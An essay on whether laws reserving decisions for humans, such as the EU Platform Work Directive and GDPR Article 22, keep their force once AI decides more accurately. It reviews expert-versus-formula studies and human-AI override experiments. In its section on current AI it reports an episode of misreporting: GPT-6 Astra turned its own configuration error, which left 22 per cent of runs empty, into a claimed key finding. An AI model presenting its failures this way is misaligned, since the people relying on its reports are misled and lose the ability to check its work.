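# Whether decisions reserved for humans can stay reserved once AI decides better

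## What a reserved decision is, and the argument that it will not last

Delivery companies in the European Union use software to hire couriers, assign jobs and set pay, but by law a person must make the decision to close a courier's account. The Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), states that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through an app "shall be taken by a human being". About 43 million people in the Union do such work, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), and an app can cut off their income overnight.

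A reservation rule is a law, directive or professional rule that requires a human to make, or give final approval to, a given kind of decision. Legislatures and public agencies have written such rules for firing workers, denying medical treatment, disciplining pupils and deciding criminal cases, and diplomats are negotiating one for weapons. The question is what happens to such a rule if AI makes the decision better than the person the rule requires.

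The courier's case illustrates most of the difficulty. To support its rule, the directive requires companies to employ enough overseers with the training and authority to overrule the software, and forbids companies from punishing them for doing so. The worker must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and can demand a review, which the company must answer within two weeks. But the directive also defines automated decision-making systems as ones that "take or support" decisions, so it allows for software advising the person who closes the account, and it does not specify how much thought that person must give the decision. The rule is also not in force everywhere. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that all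 but four missed the date.

### Forms of reservation rule

Reservation rules differ in how much they leave to the machine. From strongest to weakest, a rule may ban any machine role, require a human to decide, require a human to approve, let a human intervene, or offer human review to anyone who asks. Legislators in the United States have recently tried nearly all of these, and Khan (2026) classifies these attempts in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*.

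Bans are the simplest kind of reservation to state. A 2025 Texas law prohibits using algorithms in denying healthcare benefits. An Illinois bill on nursing lists tasks that AI may not perform, including nursing assessments, triage and discharge decisions. Under a true ban, the human has no machine output to check.

A machine may still advise on a decision that a human must make. The rule on couriers' accounts works this way, as does Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal institutions. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the directive requires specific points of human involvement during the process for systems at the two highest impact levels, and a human must make the final decision. Some drafters go further and try to prevent decisions from resting on the advice alone. A California bill that Khan discusses would allow employers to use algorithmic recommendations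 only as an aid in hiring, firing and promotion, and would require the human reviewer to compile separate evidence about the worker.

Under an approval rule, the machine may draft the decision, but it takes effect only if a human signs it. A law Washington State passed in 2026 requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, but not one that would grant it. *AllotNet* (2026) presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid with the same asymmetry. The system may queue cases for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". Approval rules can also require very little of the human. Virginia's 2025 law on critical criminal-justice decisions requires "human involvement", which could mean a lot or almost nothing.

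A power to intervene means that the machine acts and a person can stop it. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an amending law of July 2026 moved the timetable for a large group of them to December 2027. A draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons takes a similar approach. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2026) lists what the text counts as human judgment and control: a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, area and duration, a guarantee that only a human can change the mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The list does not include human approval of each strike.

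Review on request is weaker again, because the machine's decision stands until the affected person learns of it and objects.

For part of this range, engineers and soldiers say a human is *in the loop* if they must approve each action, and *on the loop* if the machine acts unless they stop it. The difference matters most when decisions come fast or in bulk, because a system with a human on the loop continues when that human does nothing, instead of halting. Khan warns that businesses can move their workers from in the loop to on the loop while reassuring the public that a human is somewhere in the process.

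Governments more often speak of a right than of a rule. *The right to human decision*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), defines it as a right to have humans with final authority review important AI decisions. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed such a right, and finds that the endorsing bodies govern most of the world's population. These endorsements come in AI ethics guidelines, which bind far less than statutes. The paper distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decider, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions entirely. Opting out has no exact place on the scale above, since it leaves the choice of decider to the person affected. The paper also notes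 that it is not always clear whether a decision is "human" or "AI", and that hybrid deciders will make it less so. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, had already found the idea spreading through European and American law without a precise definition anywhere.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known attempt to define a reserved decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

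An organisation may still automate the decision fully if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. A further clause restricts the use of sensitive data in all three cases.

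The article therefore requires a human to take some part in the decision by default, but where the contract or consent exception applies, a human need only review the decision on request. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a loan, but which lets the customer phone and ask a person to reconsider. The paper calls the article an in-principle prohibition and adds that a similar provision in the GDPR's predecessor was little used in practice.

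The scope of the prohibition depends on the word "solely". Much automated decision-making supplements human judgment, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that such systems appear to escape the prohibition. Courts and regulators have interpreted the prohibition more strictly, but the regulation's text sets no minimum for what the human must do.

Britain inherited Article 22 but has since rewritten it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a 2025 Act lets organisations fully automate most significant decisions by default, provided they inform people and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", but lets a minister define what is meaningful. Critics think this rewards token involvement. In the EU, a package of amendments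 called the Digital Omnibus included a proposal to weaken Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft compromise among member states left that proposal out. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, but negotiations on the package were still to come.

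### Formal and effective survival

A reservation rule can be repealed, but it can also stay in force and stop mattering. A rule has formal survival while it is in force and a human still signs the decisions. It has effective survival while the human's judgment still changes outcomes in a meaningful share of cases.

Suppose that software at a benefits agency drafts 1,000 refusals in a month. The law requires a human decision, so a caseworker opens each file, changes 2 of the decisions and signs them all. All 1,000 decisions are still formally human, but 998 of the applicants would have received the same answer if the agency had posted the software's letters directly.

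We cannot tell from that figure whether the caseworker reviews decisions well. If the software wrongly refused 3 people and the caseworker reversed 2 of those refusals, the software was excellent and the caseworker was careful. If it wrongly refused 60, the caseworker approved 58 wrongful refusals and caught only about 3 per cent of the errors. The rate of overrides (decisions a human makes against the machine's recommendation) is the same in both cases, so only an independent check of the files would distinguish them.

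"Meaningful" has no natural threshold either. Two changes in a thousand is close to nothing when a benefits office is sending letters, but a great deal when the changes are cancelled missile launches. Counting overrides can also miss some of a reviewer's influence, for example if designers tune the software to avoid recommendations that reviewers would reject. Still, if the reviewer changes almost nothing, directly or indirectly, the rule formally exists but no longer reserves the decision for a human.

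A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that humans often rubber-stamp automated decisions so that an organisation can claim a human decided and thereby evade legal rules (openparliament.ca). The witness did not oppose automation, and thought the best decisions come from combining people and machines well. Some American bills give businesses a reason to rubber-stamp. Khan describes versions under which even a cursory human review of, say, a healthcare document frees a business from having to disclose that it used AI.

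### The erosion argument

The case that reservation rules will not last is a case about effective survival. It has seven premises:

1. AI decides better than the human on the outcome that counts, such as whether a scan shows cancer or a borrower will repay.
2. Human involvement then costs accuracy, because someone who overrides the better decider makes the result worse on average.
3. Accuracy is the main reason for the rule, so a rule that lowers accuracy has lost its purpose.
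4. Advice can become decision without repeal. The human goes on signing, and the recommendation settles the outcome.
5. Unused skill decays, until the human could not decide unaided.
6. Liability, markets and military rivals penalise those who hold back.
7. No legal device, whether statute, constitution or treaty, resists all this for long.

The conclusion is that once AI decides better, reservation rules lose effective survival, whatever happens to their wording.

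Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, defends something close to the first three premises as a recommendation. Lobel observes that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, which is also where a more accurate decider would do the most good. The essay attributes this partly to a double standard, in which critics compare AI's failures with perfection and seldom with the human record. Lobel proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, where it outperforms people, and in some circumstances a prohibition on human intervention. For example, Lobel approves of the California governor's veto of a 2023 bill to require human safety drivers in self-driving trucks, because a trucker's override could make the road less safe. Another example comes from aviation, where aircraft may fly just 1,000 feet apart vertically only if the autopilot is flying, so the task is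 reserved for the machine.

Others share Lobel's third premise. Huq examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each of them wanting, according to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. Huq would replace it with a right to a better decision, whatever the source. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) considers motives ranging from accuracy to individual dignity and concludes that the right in Article 22 "has failed on all counts", but still wants to keep people involved by other means, before, after and above the loop. So someone can agree that the present rules fail and still deny that accuracy was their main purpose.

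In Lobel's account, legislatures would change the law openly. The fourth premise describes a less visible way for reserved decisions to pass to AI. An agency adopts software as an aid, caseloads rise because the aid saves time, and reviewers with less time per file come to rely on its recommendations. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. Each step in this ratchet is easy to take and, if the fifth premise is right, hard to reverse, because the people who could have taken the work back have lost the ability to do it (deskilling). The gradual disempowerment thesis extends the same reasoning from single decisions to whole societies.

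Some premises matter more to the argument than others. Premise 1 is the condition stated in the conclusion. Premise 4 is necessary for any rule that nobody repeals, because without it the human named in the rule would go on deciding. Premise 7 is necessary in every case, because a device that held would stop the process however strong the pressure. The argument also needs a source of pressure against the rule, or at least a reason why nobody defends it. Either premises 2 and 3 together or premise 6 can meet this need. Premises 2 and 3 leave the rule with few defenders, while premise 6 applies even to people who would like to keep the human but would lose too much by doing so. Showing that a rule rests on dignity rather than accuracy therefore removes premise 3 without refuting the argument. Where premises 2 and 3 hold, premise 6 only speeds up the process. Premise 5 is never necessary, though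 it makes the process faster and harder to reverse.

Premise 4 also depends on the form of the rule. It is strongest where the law allows machine advice but requires a human signature at the end, as the Platform Work Directive does. It does not apply where people obey a ban on machine advice, because there is no advice to mistake for a decision. For the reservation to end in that case, people would have to evade the ban, openly repeal it or make an exception that lets the machine assist.

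## How well formulas and AI decide compared with experts

The first premise of the erosion argument is that AI decides better than the person whom a rule requires to decide. Researchers began testing a version of this premise in the 1920s, using formulas that a clerk could work out on paper. Their results are still important evidence because the studies compared experts with formulas in many professions and checked both against what later happened.

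### Meehl's question

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked how a professional should combine facts about a person, such as test scores, an interview and a life history, to predict how that person will fare. In clinical judgment, professionals think the facts over, often with colleagues, and come to a view. In actuarial prediction, a fixed formula combines the facts, so everyone who applies it to the same file gets the same answer. Meehl's question was only about how to combine the facts, not which ones to collect, so a formula can include a nurse's impression that a patient is "withdrawn", as long as someone enters it as a number.

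Many professionals say they use both formulas and their own judgment. But the two often disagree, and settling the disagreement means choosing one over the other. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) give the example of a dental school, which cannot both admit and reject the same applicant.

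A comparison between experts and formulas can easily favor one side, even by accident. Both must judge the same people, because otherwise one may get easier cases. For the same reason, the expert must not be allowed to skip doubtful cases. The expert must also see all the information the formula uses. Researchers need a record of what happened to each person so that they can score the predictions. They should also test the formula on people whose records weren't used to build it, because a formula tends to fit its own data too well.

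Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which the expert and the formula were tested on different people, or in which the formula used facts the expert lacked. They kept studies in which the expert had more information than the formula used, and most of their studies were like this. This favors the expert, so it cannot explain cases where the formula did better.

The earliest comparison may be a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this count at predicting which parolees would succeed but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with a formula that predicted new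 students' grades using only their high school record and an aptitude test. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

### Why consistency helps

An invented example shows how someone with more information can predict worse than a formula. A company scores four applicants out of 10 on a test and an interview, then takes them all on for a year to see how they perform. A formula gives the two scores equal weight. An experienced manager also thinks they matter equally, and weights them equally on average, but gives more weight to the interview when reading two of the files and to the test when reading the other two.

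| Applicant | Test | Interview | Formula's score | Manager's weight on the test | Manager's score | Performance after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 7 | 25% | 6 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | 6 | 25% | 7 | 6 |
| Carl | 8 | 2 | 5 | 75% | 6.5 | 4 |
| Dina | 2 | 6 | 4 | 75% | 3 | 5 |

If the company has two permanent posts, the formula picks Ana and Ben, who turn out to be the best two. The manager picks Ben and Carl, and loses Ana. The formula wrongly ranks Carl above Dina, and it contains no knowledge that the manager lacks. The manager does worse only because the manager's weights change from file to file.

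Changing the weights is sometimes reasonable. If the manager knew that Carl's interviewer gives everyone low marks, it would make sense to give Carl's test more weight. But changes that have nothing to do with how the applicants will perform add noise, which makes the predictions less accurate.

Psychologists measure this with what they call the lens model, which Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, use to explain why experts lose. If the expert has no useful insight beyond what a weighted sum of the facts captures, the correlation between the expert's predictions and the outcomes is a product of three numbers:

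accuracy = predictability × knowledge × consistency

Predictability is the correlation that the best possible weights would achieve. Knowledge is how closely predictions from the expert's usual weights match predictions from the best ones. Consistency is how closely the expert sticks to the usual weights. If these are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, multiplying them gives the expert's accuracy, about 0.38. A formula that applies the expert's usual weights every time has a consistency of 1, which raises accuracy to 0.54. Using the best weights instead raises it only a little more, to 0.6.

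Kuncel and colleagues describe a long line of research in which a statistical model of an expert's judgments predicts better than the expert. An expert could in principle make up the difference through insights that no weighted sum captures, but they report that researchers who looked for such insights typically found that they added little or nothing.

### The size of the advantage

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts with formulas. The experts included doctors, psychologists, social workers and parole board members, and the formulas ranged from a cut-off on a single score to early artificial intelligence. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were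 substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent.

People often quote an earlier tally of the same 136 studies, in which Grove and Meehl counted 64 wins for the formula, 64 near-ties and 8 wins for the expert. In each range, these figures are at the end that most favours the formula. A method counted as winning only if its lead was at least as large as 60 per cent correct against 50. The 8 wins for experts had no obvious feature in common, so they do not point to a field where people do better. Training and experience made little difference to how experts compared with the formula.

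Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count a tie in the formula's favor, because a formula usually costs less. But the first premise requires the machine to be better, and in about half of the studies it was only about as good as the experts. A legislature that reserved those decisions for humans would spend more money but lose little or no accuracy.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found a somewhat larger gap in a meta-analysis of 67 studies. Palo Alto University's summary for forensic psychologists, *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, reports that formulas were 13 per cent more accurate overall and 17 per cent more accurate at predicting violent or criminal behaviour. The overall figure is based on 48 comparisons from the meta-analysis's strictest selection of studies.

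Hiring and admissions are closer to the decisions that legislators now want to reserve for humans. In 2013, Kuncel and colleagues compared formulas with experts on these decisions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. They matched the information available to each as closely as they could, and never gave the formula a fact that the expert lacked. They measured accuracy as a correlation, where 0 means a prediction is useless and 1 means it is perfect.

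| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula outperformed the experts in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a set of faculty ratings of 38 students. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for formulas that fit their own data too well, the formula no longer did better on two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not do better on either. They calculate that a company hiring three applicants in ten would lose about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by letting experts combine the information instead of a formula.

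Even the better method in the same table leaves most of the variation in job performance unexplained, since a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of it.

Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. A 1941 study by Wittman, which Grove and Meehl describe, illustrates the difference. Wittman's scale added up 30 items, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly identified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists, deciding in conference, identified 52 per cent. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent. Staff from the same hospital judged the results of the treatment, which may have favoured the psychiatrists.

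Grove and colleagues found that experts fell further behind formulas when the information included a clinical interview. One likely reason is that experts give too much weight to a vivid conversation. An interviewer's rating can still be useful if a formula sets its weight.

Many reservation rules divide the work the other way round. Under the Platform Work Directive, software may gather and summarise the evidence about a courier, but a person must weigh it and decide. If Kuncel and colleagues are right, this gives people the part of the job they do worse.

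### Broken legs and checklists

Meehl himself supplied the best-known case for overruling a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody should stick to the 90 per cent, because anyone can see that a broken leg makes the trip unlikely. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it.

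The broken-leg example works because the fact is beyond dispute and nearly settles the outcome. Most reasons for departing from a formula are weaker, and an expert who acts on too many of them does harm. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 80 per cent of ordinary files, but one file in 100 contains a broken leg that makes its answer wrong. If an expert reviewing 100 files reverses the formula's answer in that one and, on worthless hunches, in nine others, the expert corrects about three errors and creates about seven. Making exceptions helps only if the expert does it sparingly or is unusually good at spotting when the formula is wrong.

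AI has also narrowed the exception. A formula with three terms cannot use an unexpected fact, but a language model that reads the whole file can, if someone wrote the fact down. People still have an advantage when they know something that isn't in the file, such as what a caseworker noticed on a home visit. That advantage will be much larger in a benefits office where staff know the claimants than in one where they only see forms.

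A more serious challenge to Meehl's conclusion comes from forensic psychology, where many evaluators use a method called structured professional judgment. The evaluator rates a list of risk factors that research has linked to violence, considers how much each matters in the case, and then makes an overall judgment without using a formula. Palo Alto University describes several large reviews in which this method predicts violence about as well as actuarial scoring. Guy (2008) surveyed 113 studies and found comparable accuracy, particularly when the prediction was the evaluator's final judgment rather than the total of the ratings. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011) reached a similar result with 68 studies of 25,980 people. Viljoen and colleagues (2025) compared risk assessment tools directly with unstructured judgment and found that the tools did better.

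So most of the older studies may show only that unaided human judgment is less accurate. A rule that kept a human decider but required them to work through a tested list might lose no accuracy, at least compared with an actuarial score sheet. That comparison doesn't show how the same evaluators would do against a current AI model. Studies by the people who designed a tool also report accuracy about twice as high as independent studies do, a problem that affects both kinds of tool.

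Even tools that beat unaided judgment can often be wrong. Across 73 samples, Fazel and colleagues (2012) found that only 41 per cent of the people whom violence-prediction tools classed as high risk went on to commit a violent offence. The tools were much more accurate about people they classed as low risk, 91 per cent of whom committed no violent offence. Someone facing detention because of a high-risk label could fairly object to the decision, whether a formula or a psychologist made it.

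### Missing and mismeasured outcomes

All these studies need a recorded outcome, and the record may not match what the expert was trying to achieve. An admissions committee that makes room for promising applicants from weak schools is not trying to maximise average grades, so it will look inaccurate if researchers score it on grades. Job performance in these studies often means a supervisor's rating, which can be affected by favouritism.

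Defenders of formulas can reply that the committee should state its real aim, so that researchers can measure that instead. Formulas have still done better where researchers have tried several measures. Kuncel and colleagues found that they predicted promotion, training results and supervisors' ratings better than experts did. This reply is weaker for aims that nobody knows how to measure, such as mercy in sentencing.

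Another difficulty, which statisticians call the selective labels problem, arises when the decision itself determines whose outcomes anyone sees. Burgess could study only people the parole board had released, and companies rate only the people they hire. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with parole in Pennsylvania, where the board cannot find out how the people it keeps in prison would have behaved outside.

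Bail decisions show why it is hard to compare an algorithm with a judge. Suppose a judge jails 20 of 100 defendants and releases the rest. An algorithm would also jail 20, but only 10 of them are the same people. That leaves 10 defendants whom the judge jailed and the algorithm would release. To score the algorithm, researchers need to know what those 10 would have done if released, but there is no record because they were in jail. Researchers can estimate this from similar defendants who were released. But the judge may have jailed those 10 because of something missing from the data, such as a threat made in court. In that case they are more dangerous than they look on paper, and the estimate makes the algorithm look better than it is.

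*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) avoids much of this problem by using arrests in New York City, where cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges release many more people than others. For example, if a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a stricter one releases 80, the algorithm is made to jail the 10 it rates as riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. That leaves 80 people, the same number that the stricter judge released, and their behaviour after release is already on record. Because the two judges drew similar defendants, the two groups of 80 can be compared directly. In the real data, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges did.

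They also simulated a policy for all defendants. It could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the simulation has to estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved. "Crime" in the main analysis meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law directed judges to consider. Judges may also have cared about other things, so the team checked violent crime and racial disparities, and found that the algorithm could reduce both.

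The method cannot test an algorithm that frees people whom even the most lenient judges would jail. It also needs many deciders with similar caseloads and a clear record of what happened after each decision. Bail courts have these, and some benefits agencies might. It is hard to see how anyone would meet these conditions for decisions to dismiss a worker or approve an air strike. AI might make such decisions better even if no one could show it, and a legislature would then have to judge the first premise largely on trust.

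### Current AI against professionals

A parole formula can only score a file that people have put together. Current AI models can read the records, search for more records and write up their reasons, so in principle they could gather the information as well as combine it.

Medicine has produced some of the clearest comparisons. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024, revised 2025), tested OpenAI's o1 model on the written records of randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two experienced doctors diagnosed the same patients from the same records, and other doctors graded all the answers without knowing where they came from. The model did better than either doctor, and its lead was widest at triage, when the records held the least information. This meets most of the conditions for a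 fair comparison, and o1 is now an old model. But hospital staff had already examined the patients and written the notes, so the test again measures how well the model combined information that people had gathered. A diagnosis is also only part of a decision about treatment.

AI has done less well in broader tests of professional work. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get, and had one attempt with no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have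 rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

A November test of newer models led to the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two top models in Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high benchmark score does not guarantee work that an employer would accept.

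The kinds of failure are more informative than the averages. In October the models did well at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but worse where they had to judge what mattered. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person deciding whether to dismiss a courier for late deliveries needs to avoid the same kind of mistake, for example by noticing when a fault in the app caused the delays.

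These results and the older studies measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Meehl's successors compared the scores of a formula and an expert on one defined prediction, where both were often wrong. Epoch compared AI with the standard an employer sets for finished work, which a single serious flaw can make unusable. Epoch's tasks were not decisions about people, but the results suggest that the first premise is better supported for a defined prediction from a prepared file than for a whole decision that includes working out what happened.

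Other evidence from 2026 is similarly uneven. Fortune (2026) reported on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which AI had lower average success rates in legal and IT roles than on the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance jobs. This counts against the erosion argument, since reserved decisions often involve legal judgment, but the models in that research date from before April and better ones have come out since. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, tried Fable 5.2 before its release and concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it is close to matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that simple errors and hallucinations no longer account for the gaps, which makes them harder to describe. The gaps may also be harder for a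 human reviewer to catch.

The range of tasks that AI can do acceptably is also growing. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. No rule had reserved that task for a person, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work.

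## What a human final say does to accuracy

Even if a person is less accurate than a machine on average, giving them the final say can improve the results if they overrule the machine only where it is wrong. So the second premise of the erosion argument, that human involvement reduces accuracy once AI decides better, depends on which decisions people overrule and how often.

### The arithmetic of overrides

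Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a benefit. Reversing a wrong answer makes it right, and reversing a right answer makes it wrong. Let A be the AI's accuracy, q the share of all its decisions that the human overrides, and a the share of those overrides in which the AI was right. The human corrects q(1 − a) of all decisions and spoils qa, so

final accuracy = A + q(1 − a) − qa = A + q(1 − 2a)

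Overrides help if the AI was wrong in more than half of them, and do harm if it was right in more than half.

A reviewer can do little to improve a very accurate AI's decisions. An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who overrides 30 of the 1,000 can correct at most 10, so at least 20 overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the total number of errors rises by at least 10. In general, if the AI's accuracy is A, the reviewer can correct at most 1 − A of all decisions, so any override rate above 2(1 − A) must lower accuracy. That limit is 40 per cent for an AI that is 80 per cent accurate, 10 per cent at 95 and 2 per cent at 99. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every error. A reviewer who catches half of them lowers accuracy once the override rate passes half the limit.

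Effective survival conflicts with accuracy. If an AI is 99 per cent accurate, people can't change more than 2 per cent of its decisions without making the results less accurate.

By the same arithmetic, overriding a share q of decisions can lower accuracy by at most q, so a caseworker who changes 2 letters in 1,000 lowers it by at most 0.2 percentage points. The second and fourth premises are therefore in tension. If the fourth is right that reviewers nearly always follow the machine, the rule barely reduces accuracy, and the main reason left for repealing it is the reviewers' salaries.

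The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Washington State's law requires physician review only for decisions that deny a healthcare benefit. Suppose a wrongful denial does ten times as much harm as a wrongful approval. Then a physician who overturns denials does good on balance even if the AI was right in 90 per cent of those cases, because every nine wrongful approvals come with one prevented denial that would have done more harm than all nine. An insurer could reply that the software should use the same weights and approve doubtful claims by itself. That works if the insurer is willing and the weights are easy to state.

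### A harmful case and a helpful one

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, examine seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel with help from a real one. The counts in the paper give these figures:

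| | Knee MRI | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone (A) | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy of the clinicians alone | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Share of AI answers overridden (q) | 29% | 15% |
| Share of overrides in which the AI was right (a) | 55% | 26% |
| Final accuracy | 77.3% | 80.2% |

The radiologists' overrides lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while the endoscopists' overrides raised it by about 7. The radiologists caught a larger share of the AI's errors, reversing two-thirds of its wrong answers compared with about two-fifths for the endoscopists. But the radiologists also reversed a fifth of its right answers, which were four times as common as its wrong ones. The endoscopists reversed only about one right answer in 18.

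Campagner and colleagues prove a general result that applies to these cases. The result assumes that when the human and the AI agree, the human keeps the shared answer. If the AI is more accurate, the combination is more accurate than either alone exactly when the human's overrides are right more often than wrong. If the human is more accurate, the combination does better than either alone exactly when the human was usually wrong in the cases where they gave way to the AI.

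Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone in only three of the seven studies, and in all three the unaided clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and most overrides were mistakes. Clinicians in those four studies who were wrong when the AI was right usually kept their first answer, so they lost accuracy mainly by deferring too little. In the knee study, the radiologists were wrong and the AI right 284 times, and the radiologists changed their answer in only 46 of those cases. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest nearly the opposite.

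### Experiments on people working with AI

The same pattern appears in a much larger body of research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many reservation rules require.

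Hedges' g measures the difference between two groups by dividing the gap between them by the typical spread of scores within them. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which was better. Combining them produced a gain over both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but a loss compared with the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

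One set of experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' sample used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

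Where AI decides better, as the erosion argument requires, the average result supports the second premise. But that average covers very different experiments, many of which gave online workers short tasks they had no training for. The positive figure also matters to lawmakers, because giving a human AI advice brings a large gain over leaving them unaided, and the loss appears only when the human with AI advice is compared with AI alone.

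These experiments mostly predate the use of chatbots and other generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35), though the loss shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments. Some of the studies measured speed or creative quality, so the results are not only about accuracy.

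The loss in accuracy is also based on far fewer studies than the gain, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person makes decisions more accurate than the AI's own.

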